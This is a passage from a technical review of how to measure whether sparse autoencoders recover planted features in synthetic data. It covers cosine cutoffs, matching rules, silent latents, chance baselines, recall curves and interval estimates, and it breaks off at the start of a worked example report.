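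When the two features in a vector always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly. One reason is that the activity penalty is lower for the combinations. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the activations add up to about 0.94 on average with the combinations and to 1 with the true features. When 75% of the vectors contained a single feature, the SAEs were more likely to find the true features, but still did not find them reliably.

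Each merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its two features. At a cutoff of 0.9, precision and recall are both zero. At 0.70, both are 4/4, even with one-to-one matching, because there are as many merged latents as features and each feature can be matched to a different one. One-to-one matching therefore doesn't protect against merged latents when the cutoff is loose.

Anders and colleagues note that two sets of two features is a special case. With larger sets, the combinations outnumber the features and each combination becomes rarer. They expect SAEs to learn the true features in that case.

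The team tried to fix this by penalizing the absolute cosine between decoder columns, which should push latents apart. Some SAEs still learned the same combinations, and in others, two of the four latents collapsed onto the same direction. In two dimensions, a latent that coincides with another and is at right angles to the remaining two has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. To move away, it would have to pass through a position 45 degrees from all three, where the absolute cosines sum to 2.12, so the penalty holds it in place.

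Mixing can also be partial, as in the SAEs with too few active latents in *Sparse but Wrong*. A partly mixed latent that passes the cutoff counts as a clean match under every rule. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether later training undoes the mixing. In their model with 50 features and 11 active per vector, they started SAEs with only 2 active latents and gradually raised the number to 11. Many latents were still wrong at the end, whereas SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features. They prove that when too few latents can be active, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

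### Pairing features and latents one to one

A one-to-one count needs a rule for choosing the pairs, and the natural rule is to make as many pairs as possible. If each feature is connected to every latent that reaches the cutoff, the largest set of connections in which no feature or latent appears twice is a maximum bipartite matching. In the four-feature example at 0.70, f3 can pair with d4 or d5, but f4 can pair only with d4. A procedure that works down the list and gives each feature the first free latent that reaches the cutoff pairs f3 with d4, which leaves nothing for f4 and yields three pairs. The standard algorithms start from a pairing like this one and search for chains of swaps that free a latent for an unpaired feature. Moving f3 to d5 frees d4 for f4, which makes four pairs. When no such chain is left, the number of pairs is the largest possible.

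The table shows the counts for the dictionaries discussed so far. Each cell gives the number of features with a match, the number of latents with a match, and the number of one-to-one pairs.

| Dictionary | Features m | Latents M | At 0.90 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnass, one duplicate and one merged atom | 48 | 48 | 46 / 47 / 46 | 48 / 48 / 47 |
| Parent split among four children | 5 | 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 4 |
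| Animal and dog, absorbed | 2 | 2 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Anders and colleagues, combinations | 4 | 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| Four-feature example | 4 | 6 | 2 / 3 / 2 | 4 / 5 / 4 |

In the four-feature example, the two precisions differ by one latent at both cutoffs. That latent is d2, the near-copy of f1.

At a cutoff of 0.9, the number of pairs equals the number of matched features in every row, as it does whenever the planted features are too far apart for one latent to match two of them. One-to-one and many-to-one recall are then the same, and one-to-one precision is recall multiplied by m/M. The difference between many-to-one and one-to-one precision is the useful number, because it is the share of the dictionary's latents that are duplicates.

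SynthSAEBench uses Hungarian pairing, which maximises the total cosine without a cutoff. Counting how many of its pairs reach a cutoff can therefore give a lower number than maximum matching. Suppose two features can pair with two latents at cosines of 0.99 and 0.85, or the other way round at 0.90 and 0.90. Hungarian pairing selects the first option, because its total is 1.84 rather than 1.80, but only one of its pairs reaches a cutoff of 0.9. Maximum matching selects the second option and counts both pairs. The counts can differ only when planted features lie close together, so the difference rarely matters for random directions.

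Schnass defines two distances between dictionaries that differ in the same way but use no cutoff. The first is the largest distance from any planted atom to its nearest learned atom. The second pairs planted and learned atoms one-to-one, as closely as possible, and takes the distance between the worst pair. Suppose the planted atoms are the axes of a 100-dimensional space, and a dictionary has all of them except the first two, which it replaces with one atom halfway between them and one that points equally along all 100 axes. Every axis has a learned atom at a cosine of about 0.71 or better, so the first distance is moderate. The second is larger, because one axis has to pair with the atom that points along all 100, at a cosine of 0.1.

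The choice between any-match and one-to-one counting depends on the purpose. Any-match counting suits someone who labels latents one at a time, because a duplicate gives as correct a label as the original. But a duplicate takes up a latent that could have represented another feature, and any-match precision rises with every copy. Duplicates also complicate experiments that switch a latent off, since the other copy may still supply part of the feature. One-to-one counting penalises duplicates, but this includes copies in a wide dictionary that may do no harm.

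### Reporting splits and merges separately

A single score can't show which fault a dictionary has, so the MAIS-O43 protocol, which Plascencia implemented, counts splits and merges separately from recovery. A feature is split when two live latents have a cosine with it above 0.95, the same cutoff used for recovery. Two features are merged when a live latent is close to a combination containing at least 0.1 of each, and its cosine with each feature is at most 0.9.

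A split in this sense is a duplicate in direction, so exact copies count, as do specialised latents that differ only in their encoders. The dictionary with a parent shared among four children doesn't count, because none of its latents has a cosine near 0.95. Those latents do count as merges, since each is an equal mixture of a parent and a child. The dog latent in the absorption example also counts as a merge, so a merge count doesn't show whether the other feature has a latent of its own.

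Some mixtures fit none of the three definitions. A latent along f + 0.4g has a cosine of 0.93 with f, which is too low for recovery and too high for a merge. A latent that mixes three features equally is too far from any combination of two to count as a merge. Plascencia's 200 fits contained no merges, and only the 512-latent setting produced splits, in 5 of its 20 runs. The absence of merges rules out clean two-feature mixtures in those SAEs, but not mixtures of several features.

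### Counting distinct best matches

SynthSAEBench measures duplication without a cutoff. For each latent, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. Uniqueness is the number of different features found, divided by the number of latents. A score of 1 means that no two latents have the same nearest feature.

In Schnass's dictionary, d1 and d2 both have f1 as their nearest feature and d3 has either f2 or f3, so uniqueness is (m − 1)/m. Many-to-one precision at 0.9 has the same value, but only the merged latent d3 lowers it, whereas only the duplicate lowers uniqueness. Uniqueness can also depend on how the software breaks exact ties. In the four-feature example, d4 is equally close to f3 and f4, and d6 is at right angles to every feature, so uniqueness is either 3/6 or 4/6.

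Without a cutoff, uniqueness doesn't show whether the latents are near their features at all. Take random latents and suppose that each is equally likely to have any of the 16,384 features as its nearest. With 4,096 latents, the expected number of different features is

16,384 × (1 − (1 − 1/16,384)^4,096) ≈ 3,624

which is a uniqueness of 0.88. A dictionary that has learned nothing would therefore score well. With as many latents as features, the random level falls to 0.63. Uniqueness is useful as a check on duplication once another score has established that the latents match.

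### Crediting a group of latents

To account for splitting, a more generous rule could count a feature as found if several latents together reproduce it. Suppose two latents point along f + g and f − g, where f and g are perpendicular unit vectors and f is the planted feature. Each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with f, so neither matches at a cutoff of 0.9, but their sum points exactly along f.

Chen and colleagues allow features to be split, but not mixed, in their definition of when data determine their features. The true features are identifiable if any other set of directions that describes the same data can be sorted into separate groups, one for each feature, so that a weighted sum of each group, with no negative weights, has a cosine close to 1 with its feature. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds if, among other conditions, few features are active at once, features point in nearly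 unrelated directions and any two rarely occur together.

The last condition excludes hierarchies. It requires the share of a feature's occurrences that also contain any other given feature to be much less than 1/√m, but every occurrence of "dog" also contains "animal", so that share is 1. The limit seems to matter in practice. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions and 2,048 latents, recall at a cutoff of 0.946 dropped sharply as the share approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

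The definition is theoretical, and turning it into a score would require limits on the groups. Any direction in n dimensions is a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights, of the n axes and their negatives, so a dictionary of those 2n latents would recover every possible feature if groups could be any size and overlap freely. Random dictionaries with many more than 2n latents would almost always do the same. Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring that no direction belong to two groups, which leaves four latents per feature on average in their main synthetic comparison. The rule also requires at least as many latents as features. In the dictionary with a parent shared among four children, the four latents together have a cosine of 0.89 with the parent, but using them for the parent would leave none for the children.

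Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also allow groups of latents, but define them by activity instead of direction. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, and a group as the set of inputs on which all its latents are active. A group detects a concept if it is active on all of the concept's inputs, and separates the concept if it is also inactive on every other input in the data. Approximation, the strictest of their three notions, also penalises a group for covering regions that contain no data.

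Counting a group of latents as active only when all its members are active helps with latents that respond to too much, because adding members narrows the set of inputs. It doesn't help with splitting, since specialised latents that are never active together have no inputs in common. Testing groups also increases the chance of a lucky match, since 128 latents already give 8,256 groups of one or two.

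Zhang and colleagues argue against forcing a one-to-one assignment. They allow one latent to cover several concepts and several latents to cover one, and they record the whole pattern in a lattice, a diagram of which sets of latents share which inputs. Their notions of detection and separation also classify the four faults differently from the cosine table. Each copy of a duplicated feature separates it. A merged latent that is active for either of two features detects both but separates neither. In the absorption example, the dog latent is active on exactly the dogs, so it separates "dog", while the animal latent fails to detect "animal". At a cutoff of 0.9, the cosine table instead counts "animal" as recovered and "dog" as missed.

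## Latents that match a feature's direction but do not fire for it

All the counts so far compare planted features with decoder columns, but the encoder weights determine when a latent is active. Training adjusts the two separately, so a latent can point exactly along a feature and still not fire (stay at zero) when the feature is present. No cosine cutoff excludes such a latent. Absorption causes some of these cases. Others occur because many researchers discard the sign of the cosine.

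### Why signal-processing tests ignore the sign

In their test, Mukherjee and colleagues drew the atoms' coefficients from a normal distribution with mean zero, so about half are negative. An atom d with a coefficient of 2 contributes exactly what −d contributes with a coefficient of −2, so the data can't show which of the two the experimenter planted, and an algorithm may return either. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2005), in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, note that multiplying an atom and its coefficients by −1 leaves K-SVD's fit unchanged. The absolute cosine is therefore the right measure for such data. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) also uses it, with a cutoff of 0.95.

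A standard SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent both ends of an axis such as male and female. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK rules all follow from combining a sparsity penalty or limit with a ban on negative activations. The AbsTopK rule instead keeps the k activations that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs, so one latent can be positive on "man" and negative on "woman", as in the paper's example.

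Which cosine to use therefore depends on both the generator and the SAE:

| Planted strengths | Latent activations | Cosine to use |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign | Either sign | Absolute |
| Never negative | Either sign | Absolute |
| Never negative | Never negative | Signed |
| Either sign | Never negative | Signed, with f and −f as two planted features |

The third row covers standard SAEs on the usual generator, where aᵢ ≥ 0. The last row applies when a single planted quantity can be positive or negative. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, notes that a ReLU SAE needs at least two latents for such a quantity. If the experimenter lists only f, the signed cosine gives full credit to a dictionary that covers only the positive half, and it counts a useful latent along −f as a false positive. Listing f and −f separately avoids both errors.

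### One latent for two opposite features

Suppose two planted features point in opposite directions, f2 = −f1, and a dictionary has one latent whose encoder and decoder both point along f1. On the data vector 3 f1, the latent's activation is 3 and the reconstruction is exact. On 3 f2, the encoder produces −3, ReLU turns this into 0, and the reconstruction is zero.

The absolute cosine between the latent and each feature is 1, so recall is 2/2 at every cutoff. The signed cosines are 1 and −1, so recall with them is 1/2. One-to-one counting with absolute cosines also gives 1/2, but it may pair the latent with f2, the feature it never fires for.

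Randomly drawn directions are almost never opposite, but trained networks do produce opposite pairs, which are called antipodal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains why, using the type of network that Bal later trained, which applies ReLU to its outputs. If two features share an axis in opposite directions, activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and ReLU removes the error by setting that output to zero. The features therefore interfere only when both are active. In Bal's network each input is active 5% of the time, so both features in a given pair are active in about one vector in 400.

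### Bal's audit

Bal's audit, a preprint from July 2026, tests whether latents that match a feature also respond to it. It covers the 22 features that the toy network represents and two of the TopK SAEs, a good one that keeps four activations and a degraded one that keeps 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine and made three measurements:

- Firing: the share of 500 vectors containing only that feature on which the latent is active.
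- Ablation: the drop in the feature's output from the toy network when the latent's activation is set to zero, divided by the average change in the other outputs.
- Steering: the rise in the feature's output when the feature is absent and the latent is forced on, compared with the change in the other outputs.

In the deterministic re-run, the results at a cutoff of 0.90 were as follows. The third row is the first minus the second.

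| | TopK, k = 4 | TopK, k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matches that never fire | 2 | 3 |
| Features whose match fires | 20 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Absolute cosines of the silent matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

Raising the cutoff to 0.99 would remove only one of the five silent matches. In the good SAE, both would pass even at 0.999.

All five cases come from antipodal pairs of features. In the good SAE, latent 78 is the nearest match for both feature 1 and feature 8, whose directions in the toy network have a cosine of −0.9998. The latent points along feature 1 and fires on every vector that contains feature 1, but it never fires for feature 8. Features 0 and 5 share latent 22 in the same way, and the degraded SAE has three such cases.

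Better training would not remove these matches, because a latent that lies closer to the shared axis has an absolute cosine closer to 1 with both features. Bal therefore calls them structural. But an SAE with 128 latents in eight dimensions has room for a latent at each end of every axis. The audit checks only the nearest latent by absolute cosine, so it would miss a second latent that had a cosine of, say, 0.95 with feature 8 and fired for it. If all the matches that fire are positively aligned, signed recall is between 20/22 and 22/22 for the good SAE and between 15/22 and 18/22 for the degraded SAE.

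The degraded SAE's counts also depend on the operating system. On Linux it has 18 matches, 3 of them silent. On Windows, with the same PyTorch version, it has 19, 4 of them silent. Both systems therefore have 15 features whose match fires. Bal traces the difference to last-digit rounding, which varies because the two versions are compiled differently. The extra match is not part of an antipodal pair. Its latent has a cosine of 0.924 with the feature and narrowly misses the TopK selection. The cosine must be below 0.90 on Linux for the count to change, so the rounding differences probably grew during training.

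### What the 77% figure counts

The abstract of Bal's paper states that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 cutoff in the degraded SAE have a latent that never fires. The figure comes from the original runs, where 17 of 22 nearest matches were silent. But 22 is the number of features the toy network represents, and far fewer passed the cutoff. According to the paper's text, only one of the 17 silent matches passed the cutoff, with a cosine of 0.92.

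That configuration matched only two or three features on average in the original sweep, so probably one in two or one in three of the passing matches was silent, which is too few cases for a meaningful percentage. The other 16 silent latents belonged to features that the cosine test had already marked as missed. The re-run's figures, 2 of 22 and 3 of 18, are by contrast shares of passing matches.

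The evidence behind these figures is also limited. Bal is an independent researcher, the toy network has only eight dimensions, and the re-run trained each SAE once. Both SAEs learned from the same network, so the five silent matches involve only three distinct pairs of features. Bal tested each feature alone, so the results don't show how the latents behave when several features are active. Bal also audited a published GPT-2 small SAE, in which 7 of the 83 concepts had a match at the cutoff of 0.5, and one of the seven latents never fired. This shows that silent matches can occur in a real model, but one case in seven is weak evidence of how common they are.

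Regardless of these rates, a single latent with a cosine of 0.9998 that never fires is enough to show that a high absolute cosine doesn't guarantee a response, and ReLU explains why.

### Live latents and the share of matches that fire

For a standard SAE on nonnegative data, using the signed cosine instead of the absolute cosine removes the antipodal errors without any drawback. It does not remove latents that point in the right direction but never activate.

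Dead latents are the most extreme case. The protocol that Plascencia followed excludes them from splits and merges but lets them count towards recovery. Recall and precision should use only live latents, and the report should state the activation threshold and the number of evaluation vectors.

A correct latent for a rare feature can look dead if the evaluation uses too few vectors. Plascencia used 65,536 evaluation vectors, and the rarest feature is active in about one vector in 1,024, so it should appear about 64 times. The rarest features in the variable setting of Korznikov and colleagues are active in about one vector in 316,000. Such a feature would have a 19% chance of appearing among 65,536 vectors, and if it didn't appear, a latent that fired only for it would look dead. About 950,000 vectors would raise the chance to 95%. The experimenter controls the generator, so running the SAE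 on vectors that contain the rare feature takes less computation.

Excluding dead latents still doesn't catch latent 78, which is live because it fires for feature 1. That requires a check on each match:

φᵢ = the share of vectors containing feature i on which at least one latent matched to it is active

The definition allows any matching latent to count because a feature may be split between two latents that each fire on half of its occurrences. With absolute cosines, φ is zero for features 5 and 8 in Bal's good SAE unless another matching latent fires for them. In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature absorption test, the general feature had a perfect match but a φ of 0.8.

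A latent that is always active would have a φ of 1 for its feature, so we also need to check how often a latent fires when its feature is absent. For Plascencia's SAEs in the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, the average latent was active on 45% of the vectors and the average planted feature on 2.4%. Most features in that setting were active on about 3% of vectors. If a latent matching one of them fires as often as the average latent, at most about 7% of its activations can coincide with the feature.

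Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure both errors in SynthSAEBench by treating each latent as a classifier for its best-matching feature. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present. They average precision, recall and the resulting F1 over all latents.

These scores have the same names as the counts taken from the cosine table, but they count data vectors. They are also averaged over latents, so the average doesn't show which features have no latent. In the two-feature example above, the single latent gets a perfect F1 for f1 even though f2 is missing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the separate name GT-F1 for the firing score and GT-MCC for the mean cosine of one-to-one pairs.

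### When the direction alone is enough

Some uses of a dictionary don't need the latent to fire. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction d to the model's activation vector h:

h′ = h + αd

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes steering as adding a latent's decoder direction, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activations, which doesn't involve the encoder. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses α = 10 to push a model's output towards a concept and α = −10 to push it away. If α can be negative, a latent along −f is as useful for steering as one along f, so the absolute cosine is a fair measure of how well the dictionary supports steering.

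The silent matches in Bal's audit support this. Pushing latent 78 in the negative direction raised feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The ratio was between 143 and 261 for the other four silent matches. The median ratio for all matches was 38 in one SAE and 17 in the other.

However, Bal could find latent 78 for feature 8 only because the planted direction was known. Researchers working with language models usually find a latent by looking at what activates it. Qwen-Scope, for example, compares activations on positive and negative examples of a concept. That method would link latent 78 to feature 1, not feature 8. A researcher who then steered against feature 1 could raise feature 8 without knowing it.

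In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that language model latents that track a pattern in the input rarely have an understandable effect on the output. Removing latents with a weak output effect made steering two to three times better. This supports treating direction and firing as separate properties, though Arad and colleagues chose the useful latents by testing their effects, which a cosine doesn't measure.

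A correct direction is also useful because the encoder can be replaced. Zhu and colleagues show that an SAE's encoder amounts to one step of an iterative method for finding sparse activations, and that more steps can be run with more computation. If a latent points along f but the encoder does not activate it, a better search with the same decoder may fix the problem. A better search would not help feature 8, because no positive activation of a latent along −f can add f. Signed recall counts the repairable latent as a match but not the one along −f, and φ shows whether the current encoder uses the repairable latent. Reporting the two numbers separately is therefore more informative than combining them into one score.

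## Choosing a cutoff and reporting recovery without depending on it

An experimenter can base a cutoff on the cosine similarity expected by chance, on how much of other features a match is allowed to contain, or on what earlier papers used. Each basis supports a different claim, and the three can give very different cutoffs in the same experiment.

### Three grounds for a cutoff

The cutoff has to be high enough that random directions would rarely match a planted feature. How low this chance rate needs to be depends on the number of planted features, m. At a chance rate of 1%, random directions would match about 164 of the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench on average, but only 0.22 of Bal's 22. One minimum that accounts for this is the cutoff at which random directions would match one feature on average, which is a chance rate of 1/m. A match above this minimum shows that training found something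 related to the feature, but not that the latent contains little else.

The amount of contamination that is acceptable depends on what the latent is for. Someone who only wants to label latents might accept half a unit of another feature for each unit of the matched one, which corresponds to a cutoff of 0.89 if the two features are at right angles. Someone who plans to switch a latent off and attribute the effect to one feature might accept no more than a fifth of a unit, which requires a cutoff of 0.98. Neither cutoff depends on the dimension or the width.

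The third reason for choosing a cutoff is that an earlier paper used it. Reusing that cutoff lets readers compare the two recall figures, provided that the generators, widths and counting rules are also similar, but it doesn't justify any claim about the latents themselves.

The table applies the three grounds to a low-dimensional and a high-dimensional toy model, with absolute cosines in both.

| Ground | Bal: 8 dimensions, 128 latents, 22 features | SynthSAEBench: 768 dimensions, 4,096 latents, 16,384 features |
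|---|---|---|
| One accidental match expected | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| At most 0.5 of one other feature | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| At most 0.2 of one other feature | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same cutoff as Korznikov and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A reasonable main cutoff is the higher of the chance floor and the contamination limit. In Bal's model, the borrowed cutoff of 0.80 is useless because a random dictionary would match 71% of the features at that cutoff, and the looser contamination limit is also below the chance floor. In SynthSAEBench, a cosine of 0.20 is very unlikely to occur by chance, but 96% of such a latent's squared length lies off the feature, so the cutoff has to come from the contamination limit. A paper can also report recovery at the borrowed cutoff, along with the chance rate at that cutoff.

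Chen and colleagues derive the cutoff from the closest pair of planted features, which only ensures that no latent gets credit for two features. For 256 features in 48 dimensions, their rule gave a cutoff of 0.946, which implies that the closest pair had a cosine of about 0.55. In SynthSAEBench, the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.2, so the rule would give a cutoff of roughly 0.90.

### Reporting several cutoffs, or all of them

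The simplest way to depend less on one cutoff is to report recall at two. Naumova and Schnass (2017) used 0.99 and 0.90, and Plascencia (2026) used 0.95 and 0.90. If the two recalls are close, the choice between the cutoffs hardly matters.

A plot of R(t) and P(t) against t shows recall and precision at every cutoff. Sorting the features by best cosine gives the recall curve, which starts at 1 and drops by 1/m each time t passes a feature's best cosine. The precision curve comes from the latents in the same way, with drops of 1/M. A small change of cutoff changes the score a lot where a curve is steep and not at all where it is flat. Drawing the chance rate on the same axes shows where recall exceeds what random directions would score.

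Recall curves can also rank two methods without a cutoff if one curve is above the other at every t. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the cutoff, as it does in Plascencia's results. The best-aligned setting with 256 latents has a median best cosine of 0.727, against 0.712 for the setting with 512 latents, so it recovers slightly more features at a cutoff of about 0.72. At 0.90, the larger dictionary recovers more, with 34 features to 23.

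SAE papers rarely report recovery at more than one cutoff. Of five recent studies with planted features (Bal; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; Chen and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues; Plascencia), only Plascencia's counts features at two cutoffs, and none appears to plot recall against the cutoff. These five don't cover the whole field, but they include the most detailed recent studies.

Some papers publish close substitutes for the recall curve. Plascencia gives a histogram of the features' best cosines for one setting. Recall at t is the share of features in the bars to the right of t, so the histogram contains the same information as the recall curve, up to the width of its bars. Chen and colleagues give histograms for the latents and mark the average for randomly initialized latents, which gives a chance baseline. They also plot a full curve against the cutoff, but it shows the consistency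 of latents between training runs on a real language model, not recovery.

### Precision–recall curves

Sweeping t also gives pairs of precision and recall values, which an experimenter can plot against each other. Raising t makes the definition of a match stricter, which lowers both precision and recall. In the four-feature example, the pair (recall, precision) falls from (4/4, 5/6) at a cutoff of 0.70 to (2/4, 3/6) at 0.90 and (1/4, 1/6) at 0.99. The usual precision–recall curve for a search engine or classifier shows a trade-off, because a stricter threshold returns fewer items, so recall falls while precision usually rises. A reader who expects the same trade-off here could misread the plot.

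To get a real trade-off, the experimenter can hold t fixed and rank the latents by something that doesn't depend on the planted features, such as how often each one activates. Precision and recall are then computed for the first latent, the first two, and so on. Suppose that the ranking in the four-feature example is d1, d4, d3, d2, d5, d6, and that the cutoff is 0.90 with one-to-one counting:

| Latents included | Pairs | Recall | Precision |
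|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| d1, d4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| d1, d4, d3 | 2 | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| all six | 2 | 2/4 | 2/6 |

Precision falls as the list gets longer, while recall stops rising at 2/4. This kind of curve is useful for wide dictionaries, where a researcher might examine only the most active latents and want to know how many of them are correct.

### Averaging over a range of cutoffs

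Object detection has the same problem. A detector draws a box around each object in an image, and the test compares that box with one drawn by a person. It scores the match by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score runs from 0 to 1, so the test needs a cutoff to decide which boxes count as correct.

The object detection benchmark PASCAL VOC used a single cutoff of 0.50. COCO, a later benchmark, computes average precision, a summary of the precision–recall curve, at ten cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and takes the mean. According to the user guide for Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024), averaging rewards detectors that place their boxes more accurately. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists the mean as COCO's primary score, along with separate results at 0.50 and at a "strict" 0.75.

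Applying the same ten cutoffs to the four-feature example gives a recall of 4/4 at the five cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.70, 3/4 at the next three, 2/4 at 0.90 and 1/4 at 0.95. Mean recall is 0.80, and mean precision with many-to-one counting is 0.70.

The range of 0.50 to 0.95 doesn't transfer well to cosines, though. Half of the ten cutoffs are at or below 0.70, where a latent halfway between two features at right angles counts as a match for both. In Bal's eight dimensions, most of the range is also below the chance floor. Equal steps in cosine also give unequal steps in angle, since moving from 0.50 to 0.55 tightens the angle by 3.4 degrees and moving from 0.90 to 0.95 tightens it by 7.6. A range for cosines should start above both 0.71 and the chance floor, and a paper that averages over cutoffs should include the range in the score's name.

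### The area under the recall curve

Averaging recall over every cutoff from 0 to 1 gives a familiar number. Write cᵢ for the best cosine of feature i, and suppose that none of the cᵢ is negative. Let [cᵢ ≥ t] be 1 if the feature reaches the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. Then R(t) is the average of [cᵢ ≥ t] over the features, and

∫₀¹ R(t) dt = (1/m) Σᵢ ∫₀¹ [cᵢ ≥ t] dt = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ

The last step holds because [cᵢ ≥ t] equals 1 from t = 0 up to t = cᵢ and 0 after that, so its integral is cᵢ. The area under the recall curve is therefore the mean of the features' best cosines.

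In the four-feature example, the mean is (1.00 + 0.93 + 0.85 + 0.71)/4, or 0.87. The area, summed step by step, is 0.71 × 1 + 0.14 × 3/4 + 0.08 × 2/4 + 0.07 × 1/4, which is also 0.87. By the same argument applied to the columns, the area under the many-to-one precision curve equals the mean best cosine of the latents, which is 0.74 here.

With signed cosines, a feature's best cosine is negative if every latent points away from it. Such a feature adds nothing to the area but lowers the mean, so the area is slightly larger than the mean. Integrating from −1 instead and subtracting 1 makes the two equal again.

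By the identity, Conjecture's mean max cosine similarity is the area under the curve, apart from any negative cosines, and the distance κ of Mukherjee and colleagues is the area above the curve for absolute cosines. These scores therefore average over all cutoffs, including those that no one would accept. Random directions also have area under the curve, because every dictionary has a recall near 1 at very low cutoffs. That area would be about 0.8 in Bal's space and about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

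Dictionaries with different recall curves can also have the same area. The earlier example, with half its features at 0.99 and half at 0.35, has an area of 0.67 and a recall of 50% at 0.90. A dictionary with every feature at 0.67 has the same area, but its recall at 0.90 is zero. Medians can have the same problem. Two of Plascencia's settings have median best cosines of 0.473 and 0.472, but one averages 0.2 features per run at 0.90 or above and the other averages 2.2.

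An average over a limited range avoids part of the problem. If the range runs from a to b, the identity becomes

average recall from a to b = (1/m) Σᵢ min(max(cᵢ − a, 0), b − a) / (b − a)

so a feature earns nothing below a, full credit above b and partial credit in between. For a range from 0.75 to 1.00, the four features earn 1, 0.72, 0.40 and 0, and the average is 0.53. The merged latent d4, which contributed 0.71 to the full area for f4, now contributes nothing.

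Naumova and Schnass use two other summaries for dictionaries that start close to the planted one: the largest distance from a planted atom to its nearest learned atom, and the mean of these distances. The largest distance corresponds to the cosine cutoff above which recall falls below 1. The mean distance can differ between dictionaries with the same mean cosine, because distance grows quickly as the cosine drops from 1. For example, two atoms at cosines of 1.00 and 0.96 have the same mean cosine as two at 0.98, but their mean distance is 0.14 instead of 0.20.

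### Spread over runs and features near the cutoff

A recovery count varies with random choices, including the starting weights, the training data and the planted features. Repeating training with new starting weights measures only the variation due to those weights. The report should give the mean and spread over runs, and state what changed between them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train five SAEs at each sparsity setting. They built their benchmark partly because scores on real language models vary so much between runs that small improvements are hard to detect. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs per setting, and their final losses agreed to three decimal places. Similar losses don't guarantee similar numbers of features recovered at a strict cutoff, since only 44 of the 200 runs had any feature matched at 0.95.

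Pooling results across settings can hide which settings produced the matches. Of the 215 matches that Plascencia found at a cutoff of 0.95, about 184 came from the 20 runs with 512 latents. The match rate was 3.6% in those runs and under 0.1% in the other 180, but the pooled rate was 0.42%.

Features close to the cutoff also make the result unstable. In the four-feature example, f3 has a best cosine of 0.85 after rounding, but the decoder entries 0.85 and 0.53, treated as exact, give 0.849. At a cutoff of exactly 0.85, rounding therefore determines whether f3 counts. Plascencia computed all outcome measures in higher numerical precision than the training used and tested the code on boundary cases. A report can also give recall at t − 0.02 and t + 0.02 to show how many features a small disturbance could move across the cutoff.

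### An interval for zero recoveries

If none of N independent runs recovers the full dictionary, the true recovery rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance that a run succeeds. The chance that all N runs fail is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

which is close to 3/N when N is large. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For the 20 runs in each of Plascencia's settings it is 13.9%, and for all 200 runs it is 1.5%. Plascencia presents the second figure as descriptive, because the 200 runs come from ten different settings and need not share one success rate.

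The later grid of 3,300 runs would give a bound of 0.09%, or 0.14% without the 1,100 runs that had too few latents to succeed. All the runs used the same draw of planted features, so N is only 1 for estimating how often a new random dictionary would be recoverable, and the bound for that is 95%.

The same formula applies when every run succeeds. In Bal's original sweep, the SAE that keeps four activations recovered the 22 features in all three runs, with a reported spread of zero. A method that succeeds only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in twenty. When an outcome occurs in only some runs, the exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible rates. Plascencia found split features in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 49%.

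These intervals treat each run as one trial. Treating every feature as a separate trial makes them much narrower, but features in one run share the same training and affect one another, as the opposite pairs in Bal's network do.

### Fixing the cutoff in advance

An experimenter who chooses the cutoff after seeing the results can pick the most favourable one, even without meaning to. If two methods have recall curves that cross, the choice of cutoff determines which method has the higher recall.

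Plascencia's preregistration avoided this. An experimenter can also fix a rule instead of a number. Chen and colleagues' rule depends only on the planted features, and the chance floor depends only on n, m and M, so both are known before training starts. Registering a cutoff does not make it a good one, and the experimenter still needs to state the reason for it.

Experimenters can choose the sparsity setting, like the cutoff, after seeing the results. They usually try several settings and report the best, which depends on the score. Shi and colleagues report that in a 2026 audit by Chanin, decoder directions were closest to the truth at one number of active latents and latent firing at another. Choosing the setting on one set of runs and reporting recall on fresh ones removes the advantage of picking the luckiest result.

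### A worked report for the four-feature example

Suppose that the experimenter plans to label the latents and fixed a main cutoff of 0.90 before training for that reason. All six latents are live. The report could then consist of these points and the table below them:

- Set-up: four planted features at right angles in six dimensions, and a dictionary of six latents. With only one trained dictionary, there is no spread over runs.
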